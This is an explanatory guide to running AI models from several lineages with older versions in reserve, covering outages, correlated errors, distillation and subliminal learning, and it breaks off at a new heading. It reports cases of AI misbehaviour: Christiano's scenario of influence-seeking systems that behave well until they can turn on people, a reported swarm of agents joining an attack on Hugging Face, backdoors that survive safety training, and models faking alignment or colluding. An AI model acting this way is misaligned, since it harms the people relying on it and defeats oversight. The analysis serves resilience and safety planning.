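# Running a mix of AI model lineages with trusted older versions in reserve

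## What a mixed portfolio of AI models is and what it guards against

An organisation with a mixed portfolio of AI models divides its work among models of separate origin, introduces each new model gradually, and keeps an older one ready to take over. Like a second supplier or a spare generator, the portfolio is meant to prevent any single fault or attack from stopping all the work at once. Organisations that run everything on one model have all their work interrupted when it fails, but they often have good reasons for the choice, since one model costs less to test than three and may be the best available.

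### Terms

An AI *model* is a program whose behaviour comes mainly from numbers a computer adjusted during training, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. These numbers are the model's *weights*, and a large language model, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, has billions of them. The company that trains a model is its *developer*, and the organisation that deploys it is the *operator*. If a bank used Claude to screen its payments, the bank would be the operator and Anthropic the developer.

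A *version* is one fixed set of weights in service, which an operator can identify and run again. Product names don't reliably identify versions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company released five major updates to GPT-4o within a year of launch, each with new training and all under the same name. A single model can also have two names. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are one underlying model, which Anthropic sells with strong safeguards as Fable and with fewer as Mythos. Behaviour can also change while the weights stay fixed. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, the software developer Simon Willison noted Anthropic's statement that it does not change a released model's weights without changing the version number. Yet a botched upgrade of the software that runs the model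 lowered the quality of some of Opus 4.1's answers for 56.5 hours.

A *generation* is a major new model that replaces or joins a developer's previous one. A *lineage* is all the models that descend from the same training pipeline, whether through shared weights, shared training data or *distillation*, in which one model learns from another's outputs. Successive generations from one developer usually belong to one lineage. Models from two developers may also share a lineage if one company distilled the other's model. An operator's *portfolio* is all the models it has in service or in reserve, together with the functions each one performs. A *monoculture* exists where many functions or organisations depend on the same model or on very similar ones.

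A hypothetical company gives AI models one million tasks a day, including customer service, fraud screening and changes to its own software code. All its figures are illustrative. The mix of work matters because a customer who gets a bad answer can ask again, but the money from a fraudulent payment may be gone for good, and a faulty code change can go unnoticed for months before it does any harm.

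### Three practices

This company could keep several lineages in service. One developer's model might answer customers while another's screens payments, so a fault in one would leave the other function running. The company could also split one function between two lineages, but it would then have to test two models for the same job.

When a developer releases a new generation of its model, the company could adopt it by *staggered rollout*. It first gives the new model a small share of the work, say 10,000 of the million daily tasks, then watches the results and increases the share in steps. A fault that testing missed would then reach 1% of the tasks on the first day instead of all of them.

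The company could also keep a *reserve version*, an older version that is ready to take over a function if the current model fails or its developer withdraws it. The move from the current model to the reserve is a *switchover*. An older version is attractive because the operator has watched it work and knows many of its weaknesses. Those weaknesses remain, however, and the older version may well do the job worse than the current model under normal conditions.

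### Four ways of losing everything at once

A model can become unavailable. On 13 November 2026 Claude went down twice, according to Hindustan Times' *Claude suffers two outages in one day*. A login fault lasted about two hours. Then, for about two and a half hours, a wider fault degraded the chatbot, the coding tool and the programming interface companies use to send in work. The illustrative operator sends out nearly 42,000 tasks an hour, so a complete stop of two and a half hours would delay about 104,000 tasks.

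A model from another developer would normally keep working through such an outage, but not always. ChatGPT, Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok all failed on the morning of 3 September 2026, which *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) called unusual. *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (Xinhua, 2026) gives the companies' explanations: an infrastructure fault at Anthropic, a routing error at OpenAI, and an outage at SpaceXAI's Memphis computing centre that also affected partners using the centre. No public information confirmed that this was a *common-cause failure*, in which a single event caused all three outages. The fault at Anthropic affected several Claude models at once, so an older Claude on the same servers would have been a poor backup.

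Governments can also make a model unavailable. In March 2026 the US Department of Defense declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over safeguards on military use. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products then in use in military operations (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). The arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin told the press that it expected minimal impact because it didn't depend on a single vendor of language models for any portion of its work (Fortune, 2026). This was a forecast from a company with reason to sound calm, but it describes what an operator hopes to get from a second lineage.

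A model can also stay in service and make the same mistake everywhere. OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. The model served hundreds of millions of people, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. The update made it sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April, which took about 24 hours and ended the trouble. It is less clear whether a slower rollout would have helped. OpenAI had first tried the update on a small number of users, and they liked it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but no test before launch measured sycophancy, so a longer trial with the same measurements might also have missed the problem.

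Attackers gain from uniformity as well. Every copy of a version has the same weights, so an input that gets past the safeguards of one copy will probably get past those of the others. The clearest public case was mild. Soon after the release of Fable 5 in June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way around some of its safeguards. Anthropic concluded that the method opened up only routine defensive security work, which older and rival models could also do, but the report led to a government order, and the company suspended the model for all users. Every operator lost the model because of one bypass, although no criminal had used it against them. Uniformity also made the repair simpler, which is a fair point in favor of relying on a single, well-tested model. Anthropic trained one improved filter, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, instead of having to fix many different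 systems.

The remaining danger is that copies of a model share an aim that nobody wanted and act on it together. This matters most with *agents*, models that carry out a task over many steps with tools and little supervision. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that in July 2026 roughly 1,200 agents from OpenAI's experiments with several of its models made contact with each other, although the company had meant to isolate them. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to the report. An operator running two versions from one developer should therefore not count on one to stay out of what the other does.

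The three practices protect against these dangers unevenly.

| Danger | Several lineages in service | Staggered rollout | Older version in reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model becomes unavailable | Strong, unless the lineages share infrastructure | Little help | Strong, if it runs on separate infrastructure and the same order does not cover it |
| The same mistake everywhere | Limits the share of work affected | Strong, if someone measures the right thing | Strong, if it lacks the fault |
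| One attack works on every copy | Limits the damage to the models on which the attack works | Some help, while the new model's share is small | Helps if the attack fails on the older version |
| Copies act together on an unwanted aim | Limits the number of copies that share the aim | Weak against a model that behaves well until misbehaviour pays | Helps if the older version lacks the aim |

The column for several lineages also depends on the lineages failing separately. But the blogger prue (2025), who wants governments to buy a portfolio of models from several providers, writes in *AI in Government* that the leading models use variants of one network design, train on overlapping internet data, and are tuned in increasingly similar ways. One flaw could therefore surface in several of them. That would be *correlated failure*, in which two or more models fail together more often than they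 would if their failures were independent.

### Correlated automation failure

Correlated failure is also central to *What failure looks like* (2019), a well-known account by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano of how AI could go wrong for a whole society. In it, people hand over more and more work to useful systems and find one day that they cannot take it back. Christiano wanted this account to replace the picture of one malicious machine that takes its makers by surprise.

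During training, developers search through enormous numbers of policies, or ways of behaving, and keep the ones that score well. A policy that seeks influence will also score well, because performing well helps it gain influence. Christiano did not claim to know how often training would produce such policies. He worried because many different goals lead to influence-seeking, while the intended goal is a narrow target. But he also saw some reason for hope, since training changes policies gradually and might reach roughly the right behaviour before influence-seeking becomes sophisticated enough to earn a good score.

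Once deployed, influence-seeking systems behave well for as long as doing so gains them influence. They make money for their owners and give reasonable advice, so people consult them more. Tests for good behaviour do not remove them, because passing serves that aim. Any check on them works only while the checkers understand more than the systems do, and once people automate the checks, the automated checkers come under the same pressure to seek influence. Occasionally a system fails badly on a small scale (Christiano imagines an automated corporation that takes the money and runs). People deal with these failures, and if they do it well, they may never see a medium-sized failure that would warn them.

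Meanwhile, society grows more dependent on automated systems, until it could no longer recover if many of them failed together. An influence-seeking system may then gain more from the aftermath of a collapse than from continuing to serve well. Christiano expected the collapse to begin with an outside shock, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when the institutions that keep the systems in check are already weak. In his scenario, a few systems fail, which enlarges the shock and puts other systems in conditions unlike those of their training. These fail too, presumably including many that had no hidden aim, and frightened people make matters worse. Afterwards the influence-seeking systems remain, and are probably too sophisticated for anyone to remove.

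One commenter on the essay doubted that incentives would change, arguing that the systems with the most influence also have the most to lose from a catastrophe and so should police one another. The world might not recover if every national leader launched a coup at once, the commenter said, but that does not make it likely. Another commenter replied that a system might expect people to take back its influence unless it struck first. This commenter added that strong coordination is not necessary, citing China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power for themselves during the same collapse. The first commenter then narrowed the question to whether enough systems could coordinate while others opposed them, and thought this would be difficult for systems as powerful as companies but fairly easy for systems as powerful as countries.

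Mixing lineages does not by itself prevent the failure Christiano describes. Models of different lineages are less likely to share a particular aim, and some might even oppose the rest, as the doubter hopes, but his mechanism does not require a common aim. It requires that many systems, each for its own reasons, reach a point where good behaviour no longer benefits them. Reducing dependence on AI would remove that point, and Christiano found it hard to see how unaided people could withstand such a failure without a large and possibly very expensive effort to do that. All of this is argument rather than observation, and he granted that any precise vision of catastrophe is very unlikely to come true as told.

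### Why the average failure rate misleads

In Christiano's account, the risk depends on how much fails at once relative to how much people can repair, and very little on the average failure rate. Simple arithmetic shows why the same is true for a single operator.

Suppose the illustrative operator's staff can redo 50,000 failed tasks a day. If each of the million daily tasks has an independent 1% chance of failing, about 10,000 fail each day, rarely more than a few hundred above or below that, and the staff keep up easily. If the model instead works perfectly for 99 days and fails at every task on the hundredth, the average is still 10,000 failures a day, but the staff then have a million tasks to redo at once. That is 20 days' work, and new tasks keep arriving.

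If the operator instead splits the work equally between two lineages, each of which fails completely on one day in a hundred, the average loss stays the same. The chance of total loss can fall, by an amount that depends on how often the two lineages fail on the same day. If their failures are independent, both fail on the same day once in 10,000 days, or about once in 27 years. If they always fail together, total loss still happens once in 100 days, and the operator has paid for a second model and gained nothing.

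Partial losses become more common in exchange. If failures are independent, exactly one of the two models is down on about 2 days in 100, and 500,000 tasks fail on each of those days. That is still ten times what the staff can redo, so this operator also needs a reserve version that can take over most of the failed model's work. If the second lineage is weaker than the first, the average failure rate will also rise. Judging by the average alone would then mean rejecting the portfolio, which would be right for an operator that could recover from losing all its work at once.

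Christiano argues that influence-seeking AI systems would turn against people once society could no longer recover. On this account, keeping the largest simultaneous loss small enough to repair would also remove much of the systems' reason to turn. A single operator can do this only for its own work. If its competitors all depend on one model, society may still be unable to recover.

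## Finding out whether two models are of different lineage

A second model protects an operator only if it keeps working when the first one fails, and models from different brands can still fail together. The operator has to find out what the models have in common, and it makes sense to start with the ties that would cause the most shared failures. From strongest to weakest, these are shared weights, training on another model's outputs, shared pretraining data, and a shared alignment method, agent software and cloud host.

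Proving a tie between two models is much easier than ruling one out. Matching weights prove a tie, but no outside test can show that two developers never trained on the same material. An operator can therefore record each possible tie as shared, separate or unknown, and treat "unknown" as "shared" wherever losing both models at once would do the most harm. The illustrative operator would do this for fraud screening and code changes more than for customer service.

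Shared training data helps determine whether two models belong to the same lineage, but it is a matter of degree. Most large language models learn from much the same web pages, so if any overlap counted, nearly all of them would belong to one lineage. Two models of separate lineage can still fail together if they share an alignment method, agent software or a host.

### Weights

Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can then *fine-tune* such an open model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. When two companies fine-tune the same open model, their products have much the same knowledge and many of the same weaknesses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) cites experiments by Hubinger and colleagues in which standard safety training failed to remove a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains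 a certain trigger. A backdoor planted in an open model could likewise survive in every product built on that model.

If both sets of weights are public, the operator can compare them directly, since a fine-tuned model's weights usually stay close to the original's. The publisher's name is a poor guide to lineage. For example, *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) used copies of Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma published by a third company, Unsloth.

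If the weights are secret, the operator has only clues. One is how a model splits text into *tokens*, the word fragments it processes and for which suppliers usually charge. Two services that report identical token counts for a hundred unusual strings of text probably split text in the same way. That is a reason to ask about the weights, though developers also borrow one another's methods of splitting text. Asking a model who made it is close to useless, because the answer may come from the *system prompt*, the standing instructions it receives before the user's message. One experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used a system prompt that introduced a Qwen model as ChatGPT.

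### Outputs of another model

A distilled model can have its own weights and still make its teacher's mistakes, because its training data included the teacher's wrong answers and needless refusals. If the illustrative operator's second fraud screener was distilled from the first, both might pass the same suspicious payments.

Developers sometimes distil models openly. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, along with six smaller models made by fine-tuning Qwen and Meta's Llama on R1's outputs. Each of the six therefore has ties to both DeepSeek, which produced its fine-tuning data, and the developer of its original weights.

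Other cases are in dispute. OpenAI told the Financial Times that same month that it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, which OpenAI's terms forbid. When *Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025, DeepSeek's researchers denied that R1 had learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train R1's base model contained answers from those models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Those figures come from Anthropic's records, which outsiders cannot inspect.

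An operator cannot judge such disputes. It can read what each developer has published about its training data and look for unusual mistakes that two models share. Statistical tests of agreement make that search more systematic, but even close agreement does not show why the models agree. For planning, a credible accusation is enough to change the entry from "separate" to "unknown".

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

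Distillation can also transmit traits that aren't visible in the training data. Cloud and colleagues showed this in 2025, in experiments published in *Nature* the following year. They used a system prompt or fine-tuning to give a teacher model a trait, such as a favourite animal or a tendency towards misaligned behaviour. The teacher then produced number sequences, code or reasoning on unrelated subjects, and a filter removed anything that referred to the trait. The researchers fine-tuned one student on the remaining data and a control student on similar data from a model without the trait. The first student named the teacher's favourite animal as its own more often than the control did.

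The researchers called this *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that, in the original experiments, it worked as long as teacher and student started from the same base model. The paper also describes later work by Schrodi and colleagues, who traced most of the effect to a few positions in the data where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. When they left these positions out of the training, the effect mostly disappeared. The shared base plausibly matters because a love of owls shifts a few of the teacher's number choices in a way peculiar to its weights. A student with the same starting weights can most easily reproduce those choices by taking on some of the love of owls, while in an unrelated model the two have no such connection.

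Van der Weijden and colleagues repeated the animal experiment on open models and confirmed the effect, but found it uneven. In a new test with politicians, a Qwen student trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, against 0.06% for the control. Yet students of teachers that favoured elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. Chess moves carried preferences more weakly than numbers, and a third model, Ministral, showed almost no effect. Reading the data would not have helped an inspector, since a simple statistical classifier scored 0.53 at telling a teacher's number sequences from the control's, where guessing scores 0.50.

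Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning occurs under narrower conditions. Most experiments on open models use LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The effect was strongest at intermediate sizes of this addition and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. In a test of a preference for wolves, a Qwen student mentioned wolves in about 50% of its answers under the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% with no system prompt, close to the 9% before training. The researchers did not find the effect in Llama 3.1. They conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of LoRA settings. That may be right for open models, but Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service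 works.

*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that backdoors and some skills can also transfer this way. In one experiment, training on unrelated data raised students' accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8%, although they remained less accurate than their teachers. A student may also acquire a trait related to its teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that teachers with a favourite colour often made students more likely to name related colours, so a test for the teacher's exact trait could miss what the student had learned.

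The hidden route matters most to an operator within one family of models. A new generation that starts from the same base as its predecessor and trains on the predecessor's outputs could inherit a trait that no filter catches. This affects how far the operator can trust the predecessor as a reserve. Traits could also pass this way between two companies' models if both are fine-tuned from the same open model and one trains on the other's outputs. Hidden transfer is unlikely between models whose developers each trained their own base. For example, DeepSeek's distilled versions of Qwen and Llama learned from R1, which has a different base, so the known mechanism gives little reason to expect hidden traits from R1 in them. They could still have learned mistakes that are visible in R1's answers.

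### Pretraining data

*Pretraining* is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text in a very large collection, much of it from the web. Two models trained on the same pages can repeat the same false claim, lack the same recent facts, or respond to the same text that an attacker planted online. A second lineage therefore offers little protection against an error that appears across most of the web.

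Developers usually publish the cutoff date of their training data but seldom the data itself. The operator can instead collect errors it knows are common in its own field, such as an outdated bank rule that many websites still repeat, and ask both models about them. Shared errors suggest shared sources, but they don't show whether the models picked them up from the same web pages or through distillation. That distinction is blurred anyway, as DeepSeek's acknowledgement suggests, because the web now contains so much text written by models.

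### Alignment method

Developers use alignment methods to make a model behave as intended. The most common is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training favours the kind they rate highly. In *reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF), another model rates the outputs according to written rules.

Dung and Mai asked which methods would fail under the same conditions, since safeguards that always fail together, like lineages that do, protect no better than one. To find out, they compared seven methods against seven conditions under which a method might fail. Besides RLHF and RLAIF, they considered:

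- weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model
- debate, in which two models argue before a human judge
- representation engineering, which finds and alters the internal activity that goes with, say, dishonesty
- iterated amplification, in which a person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs and uses the results to train a stronger one
- Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and answers questions without pursuing goals

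| Condition | Methods that it could defeat |
|---|---|
| Developers will not accept the cost or loss of performance | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI; debate unclear |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate; Scientist AI unclear |
| Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
| Models collude with one another | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate; Scientist AI unclear |
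| Narrow fine-tuning produces broadly bad behaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Judging a task is about as hard as doing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation are easy to add to today's training, and they share almost all their weaknesses. Two developers that rely on them are therefore vulnerable under the same conditions, even if they have never shared data. Suppose the illustrative operator has one developer's model write code and another's review it. If human raters could not recognise subtle security flaws, both models may have learned to favour code that only looks sound.

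An operator could itself create the narrow fine-tuning condition. Researchers have found that training a model on insecure code can make it behave badly in many unrelated areas, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. An operator that fine-tuned both its models on the same flawed code might cause the same fault in each.

Two models trained by the same method are much less closely related than two that share weights. Two developers can use RLHF with different raters and different rules, and their models may then go wrong in different places. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. They reasoned about methods and did not test trained models, and their text and table sometimes disagree. For example, they warn of deception and collusion under iterated amplification in the text, but mark the method as free of both in the table. Operators also can't easily switch to a model trained by a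 different method. Iterated amplification and Scientist AI avoid most of the weak points that RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation share, but both are expensive, and Dung and Mai knew of no leading system trained by iterated amplification.

Developers often name their training methods in the technical reports that accompany a release. If a model supplied the feedback used in training, an operator can check the report to see whether it identifies that model. If two developers used the same model for feedback, its misjudgements may have shaped both products.

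### Agent software

The software around an agent's model supplies the system prompt, connects the tools and determines which actions need a person's approval. If two unrelated models run inside the same software, one bug in its permission checks can let both delete files they should not touch. A badly worded system prompt can also mislead both. In the wolf experiment, the same trained model behaved very differently when only the prompt changed.

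Shared software is the easiest tie to discover, because operators often choose or write the software themselves. They can list its components for each function and see which appear twice. For a finished product, they can ask the supplier for a *software bill of materials*, an inventory of its components. Operators should test a candidate model inside the software it will use at work.

### Cloud host

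Two models on a shared host can go down together, even though sharing a host does not make them give the same wrong answer. The outages of 3 September 2026 show how hard it can be to establish whether models share a host. The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure* describes a May 2026 deal under which Anthropic rents computing capacity in Memphis from its rival SpaceXAI. On the morning of the outages, Grok and Claude began to fail at about 6:30 Pacific time, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). SpaceXAI did not name the affected partners, and Anthropic had not said whether its own trouble came from Memphis. Xinhua reported that OpenAI dated its routing error to 7:43, more than an hour later. The lease and the timing make a link between Grok and Claude plausible, but little connects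 ChatGPT with either.

On 18 November 2025, a failure at Cloudflare took down both Claude and ChatGPT, according to Semafor's *Cloudflare outage takes down large parts of the internet* (2025). Cloudflare runs a network that stands between websites and their visitors and serves about a fifth of all websites. Cloudflare (2025) explained the same day that its engineers had changed the access permissions of a database, which caused a file used to recognise automated visitors to double in size. The file went out to every machine in the network and exceeded a size limit in the traffic-routing software, which crashed. Errors began at 11:28 UTC, and most traffic flowed again by 14:30, after the engineers had restored an earlier version of the file.

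This could happen without a fault in either AI company's model. If the illustrative operator had reached both its suppliers through Cloudflare, the three-hour outage would have delayed about 126,000 tasks. If only one supplier, handling half the work, had depended on Cloudflare, the figure would have been about 63,000. An older version of Cloudflare's routing software kept running but rated every visitor as a bot, so customers who blocked bots turned real people away.

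The same incident shows that systems can fail at the same time without sharing a cause. Cloudflare's status page, which runs entirely outside Cloudflare's network, went down by coincidence during the outage, leading some of the engineers to suspect an attack.

To find shared hosts, an operator can search for announcements of deals like the one in Memphis and look up which company's network each supplier's web address points to. This lookup identifies only the network that receives the requests. The data centre that processes them may belong to another company, under a contract that neither side has made public.

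### Questions for a supplier

Public evidence will leave several entries marked "unknown", and the operator can then put these questions to the supplier.

1. Did you train this version from scratch, and if not, from which model did you start? A developer knows the answer but can withhold it as a trade secret. A reseller may not know.
2. Did you train it on the outputs of other models, and if so, which? A developer can answer for data that it collected on purpose, though it may refuse if the answer would admit a breach of a rival's terms. It cannot rule out model-written text among its web pages.
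3. Where did the pretraining data come from, and when does it end? Suppliers usually give the date and can refuse the rest. They cannot say how far the data overlaps with a rival's secret collection.
4. Which alignment methods did you use, and did another model supply the feedback? A developer can answer both parts, or keep the details confidential. It cannot tell whether its model and a rival's would fail under the same new conditions.
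5. Which components does your agent software contain? A supplier can produce this list, and one that refuses gives the operator a reason to build its own software or buy elsewhere.
6. Which data centres and network companies does the service depend on, and where does the work go if one fails? A supplier may refuse to give locations on security grounds. It may also be unable to answer for its subcontractors' own suppliers.
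7. Will you tell us before any of these answers changes? A supplier can refuse, but the operator can make notice a condition of the contract, at least for changes within the supplier's control.

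## Measuring how often two models fail together

Suppliers' answers will leave gaps, and an operator can fill some of them by testing the models itself. If it gives two models the same tasks and knows the right answers, it can count how often both fail and how often they make the same mistake, without depending on suppliers to disclose those figures.

The number of tasks that two models both get wrong matters because switching from one to the other doesn't fix those failures. The number on which they give the same wrong answer also matters, because the operator can't discover those mistakes by comparing the models' answers.

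### A worked example

Suppose the operator in our example tests two fraud screeners on 1,000 past payments. For each payment, each screener must choose one of four actions: release it, hold it, question the customer or report the case. These are the results.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 820 | 80 |
| **A wrong** | 60 | 40 |

Out of 1,000 payments, model A is wrong on 100 and model B on 120. If their failures were independent, we would expect both to be wrong on 10% of 12% of the payments, which is 12. Both are actually wrong on 40, more than three times as many.

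On 28 of those 40 payments, the two models choose the same wrong action, so their *agreement on errors* is 28/40, or 0.70. Some of that is luck. With three wrong actions to choose from, two models that picked among them blindly would agree a third of the time. The *chance-corrected score* is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could be:

(0.70 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.55

A score of 0 means the models agree on errors no more often than random guessers would, and 1 means they always make the same mistake.

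If these screeners handled 100,000 payments a day, both would fail on 4,000 of them, and comparing their answers would raise no alarm on 2,800 of those. For two independent models that made errors at random, the figures would be 1,200 and 400. The score alone doesn't show how often the models fail together. Two models that shared only 500 failures in 100,000 payments, and always agreed on them, would get the maximum score of 1 but still be a much safer pair.

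### Shared mistakes on two leaderboards

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured agreement on errors for every pair of models on two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's and Stanford's Helm. Both use multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. The chance rate is lower on Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten possible answers, while Helm's have four. The chance-corrected averages and the last row of the table are calculated from the published figures.

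| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Average agreement on errors | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Chance rate | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Chance-corrected average | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Extra agreement if both come from one company | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Extra agreement if both have the same base architecture | 0.08 | no data |
| Extra agreement if both are well above average in accuracy (by one standard deviation) | 0.05 | 0.14 |

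Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than chance would predict. Choosing models from different companies reduces agreement only slightly. On Helm, the expected agreement between two models of average accuracy falls from about 0.62 when they share a company to 0.60 when they don't.

Accuracy made a larger difference on Helm, where the most accurate models erred most alike. This is awkward for operators, because those are the models they most want to buy. The same pattern appeared when 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. Errors in the answer key could explain part of it, because when the key is wrong, two good models that both give the true answer will count as sharing a mistake.

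Some pairs of models made the same mistakes more often than anything known about them would suggest. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were both wrong on about 22% of Helm's questions, roughly 3,100, and gave the same wrong answer on all but about four of those (99.87%). An operator that bought both for safety would in effect have had one model. Two Llama models known to be related agreed on 97% of their shared errors. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the Google and Writer models were related, though a hidden shared ancestry would explain the result.

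Adding models also helps less than their number suggests. In a simulated job market, 20 firms each chose a model at random to rank the same applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings had been unrelated. Some of that agreement is appropriate, because a weak applicant should rank low with every firm, but applicants still had far fewer than 20 independent chances.

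These models are now several generations old. If greater accuracy does make models err more alike, current models' errors may be even more similar. That is an extrapolation, and newer measurements take a different form.

### Predicting shared mistakes from ordinary writing

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested 38 models, including versions of GPT-5.6, to see whether the way two models write can predict how often they will make the same mistakes in tests. If it can, a buyer could compare candidates without an answer key.

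Each model wrote 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts. The researchers used a file compressor, which saves space by exploiting repeated patterns, to measure how different two models' answers were. Suppose one answer compresses to 400 bytes, another to 500, and the two joined together to 800. The distance between them is the joined size minus the smaller answer's size, divided by the larger answer's size: (800 − 400) / 500 = 0.8. If the answers had more patterns in common and compressed to 550 bytes together, the distance would be 0.3.

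This raw distance partly reflects which characters a model uses, regardless of their order. Tieman and Markou therefore shuffled the bytes of every answer, measured the distances again, and kept only the part of the original distance that the shuffled text did not predict. Among pairs of similar ability, failures were less correlated when this adjusted distance was greater, but slightly more correlated when the raw distance was greater, so a buyer who relied on the raw distance would be misled.

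The researchers asked the models questions from ten benchmark families, five times each. For each pair of models, they counted how often both gave the same wrong answer, out of the cases where at least one was wrong. In the fraud example, at least one screener fails on 180 payments and both make the same mistake on 28, a rate of 0.16. Independent blind guessers with the same error rates would have a rate of 0.02. The researchers used a stricter correction for chance, which allowed for tempting wrong answers. For each question, they measured how often the other 36 models agreed when they were wrong, and used that as the rate expected for the pair by chance.

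They then ranked the pairs by adjusted distance and by correlated failure, and compared the two rankings, holding constant the models' ability and how close their answers were in meaning. The association was −0.216 on a scale from −1 to 1, with a 95% interval from −0.309 to −0.122, so more distant pairs tended to have less correlated failure. The association was negative on all ten benchmark families, but it was strong enough to rule out zero on only four of them taken individually.

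This gives a buyer real but weak guidance. The difference is useful when averaged over many pairs, since the chance-corrected failure score was 0.167 among the pairs that wrote most alike and 0.086 among those that wrote least alike. It is less useful for a single choice. If both measures follow roughly bell-shaped distributions, an association of −0.216 means that the more distant of two otherwise similar pairs will have less correlated failure about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A buyer could use the method to help draw up a shortlist, but not to certify that two models fail separately, and even the most distant pairs shared more mistakes than chance would produce.

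Individual models accounted for 61% to 85% of the variation in how pairs ranked on correlated failure, more than the particular combination did, so a buyer may do well to look for a model that shares few mistakes with any other. Tieman and Markou did not test whether choosing distant models makes a working system more reliable, and the models they tested had no tools or agent software.

### How many shared failures should one expect?

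In the fraud example, the two models had 40 joint failures, whereas independent models would have averaged 12 if every payment were equally hard. Differences in difficulty could explain the excess. Suppose 800 of the payments were easy and 200 were hard, and that A failed on 20 easy and 80 hard ones, while B failed on 20 easy and 100 hard ones. If the failures were independent within each group, they would overlap on an average of 0.5 easy payments and 40 hard ones, which is about the 40 observed. The same problem arose in experiments on voting among separately written programs.

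Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, raise this objection against much of the research on shared errors, including work by Kim and colleagues to which Garg contributed. They reanalysed data from both leaderboards using *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question. Most of the excess correlation shrank substantially, and some of it went from strongly positive to slightly negative. They also proved that a baseline with enough hidden factors can explain away any pattern of agreement, so a more detailed baseline is not necessarily better.

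Jo and colleagues show that the method has its own weakness. It treats a question as hard if many models get it wrong, so difficulty depends on which models are in the sample. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, those models seemed nearly independent, because any mistake they shared made the question count as hard. When they added other companies' models, some of which answered those questions correctly, the correlation among OpenAI's models appeared. If all models were alike, this method would detect no monoculture.

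The objection weakens some of the earlier findings more than others. Models on Helm still gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, but it is now unclear whether this is more than one should expect, and Jo and colleagues say they can't settle the question for Helm. The finding about accuracy seems to me the most vulnerable, since accurate models fail mainly on the hardest questions, where one wrong answer may be plausible enough that they all choose it.

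The evidence for an effect of shared origin is stronger. Models on Hugging Face formed two clusters that corresponded to who had made them. Neither accuracy nor subject explained the split, so Jo and colleagues conclude that some monoculture exists there.

Tieman and Markou's baseline allows for tempting wrong answers, but it uses each model's overall error rate, so two models that fail on the same hard questions still score above chance. Their failure scores may therefore all be too high. That would not by itself create their main result, a link between those scores and writing style, but the link could change with a different set of models.

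The operator loses the 40 payments whichever baseline is used, but the baseline affects the remedy. If the payments are hard for every model, a third supplier won't help and the operator needs better information or human checks. If they are hard only for these two, a different model might catch them.

### Correlated forecasts

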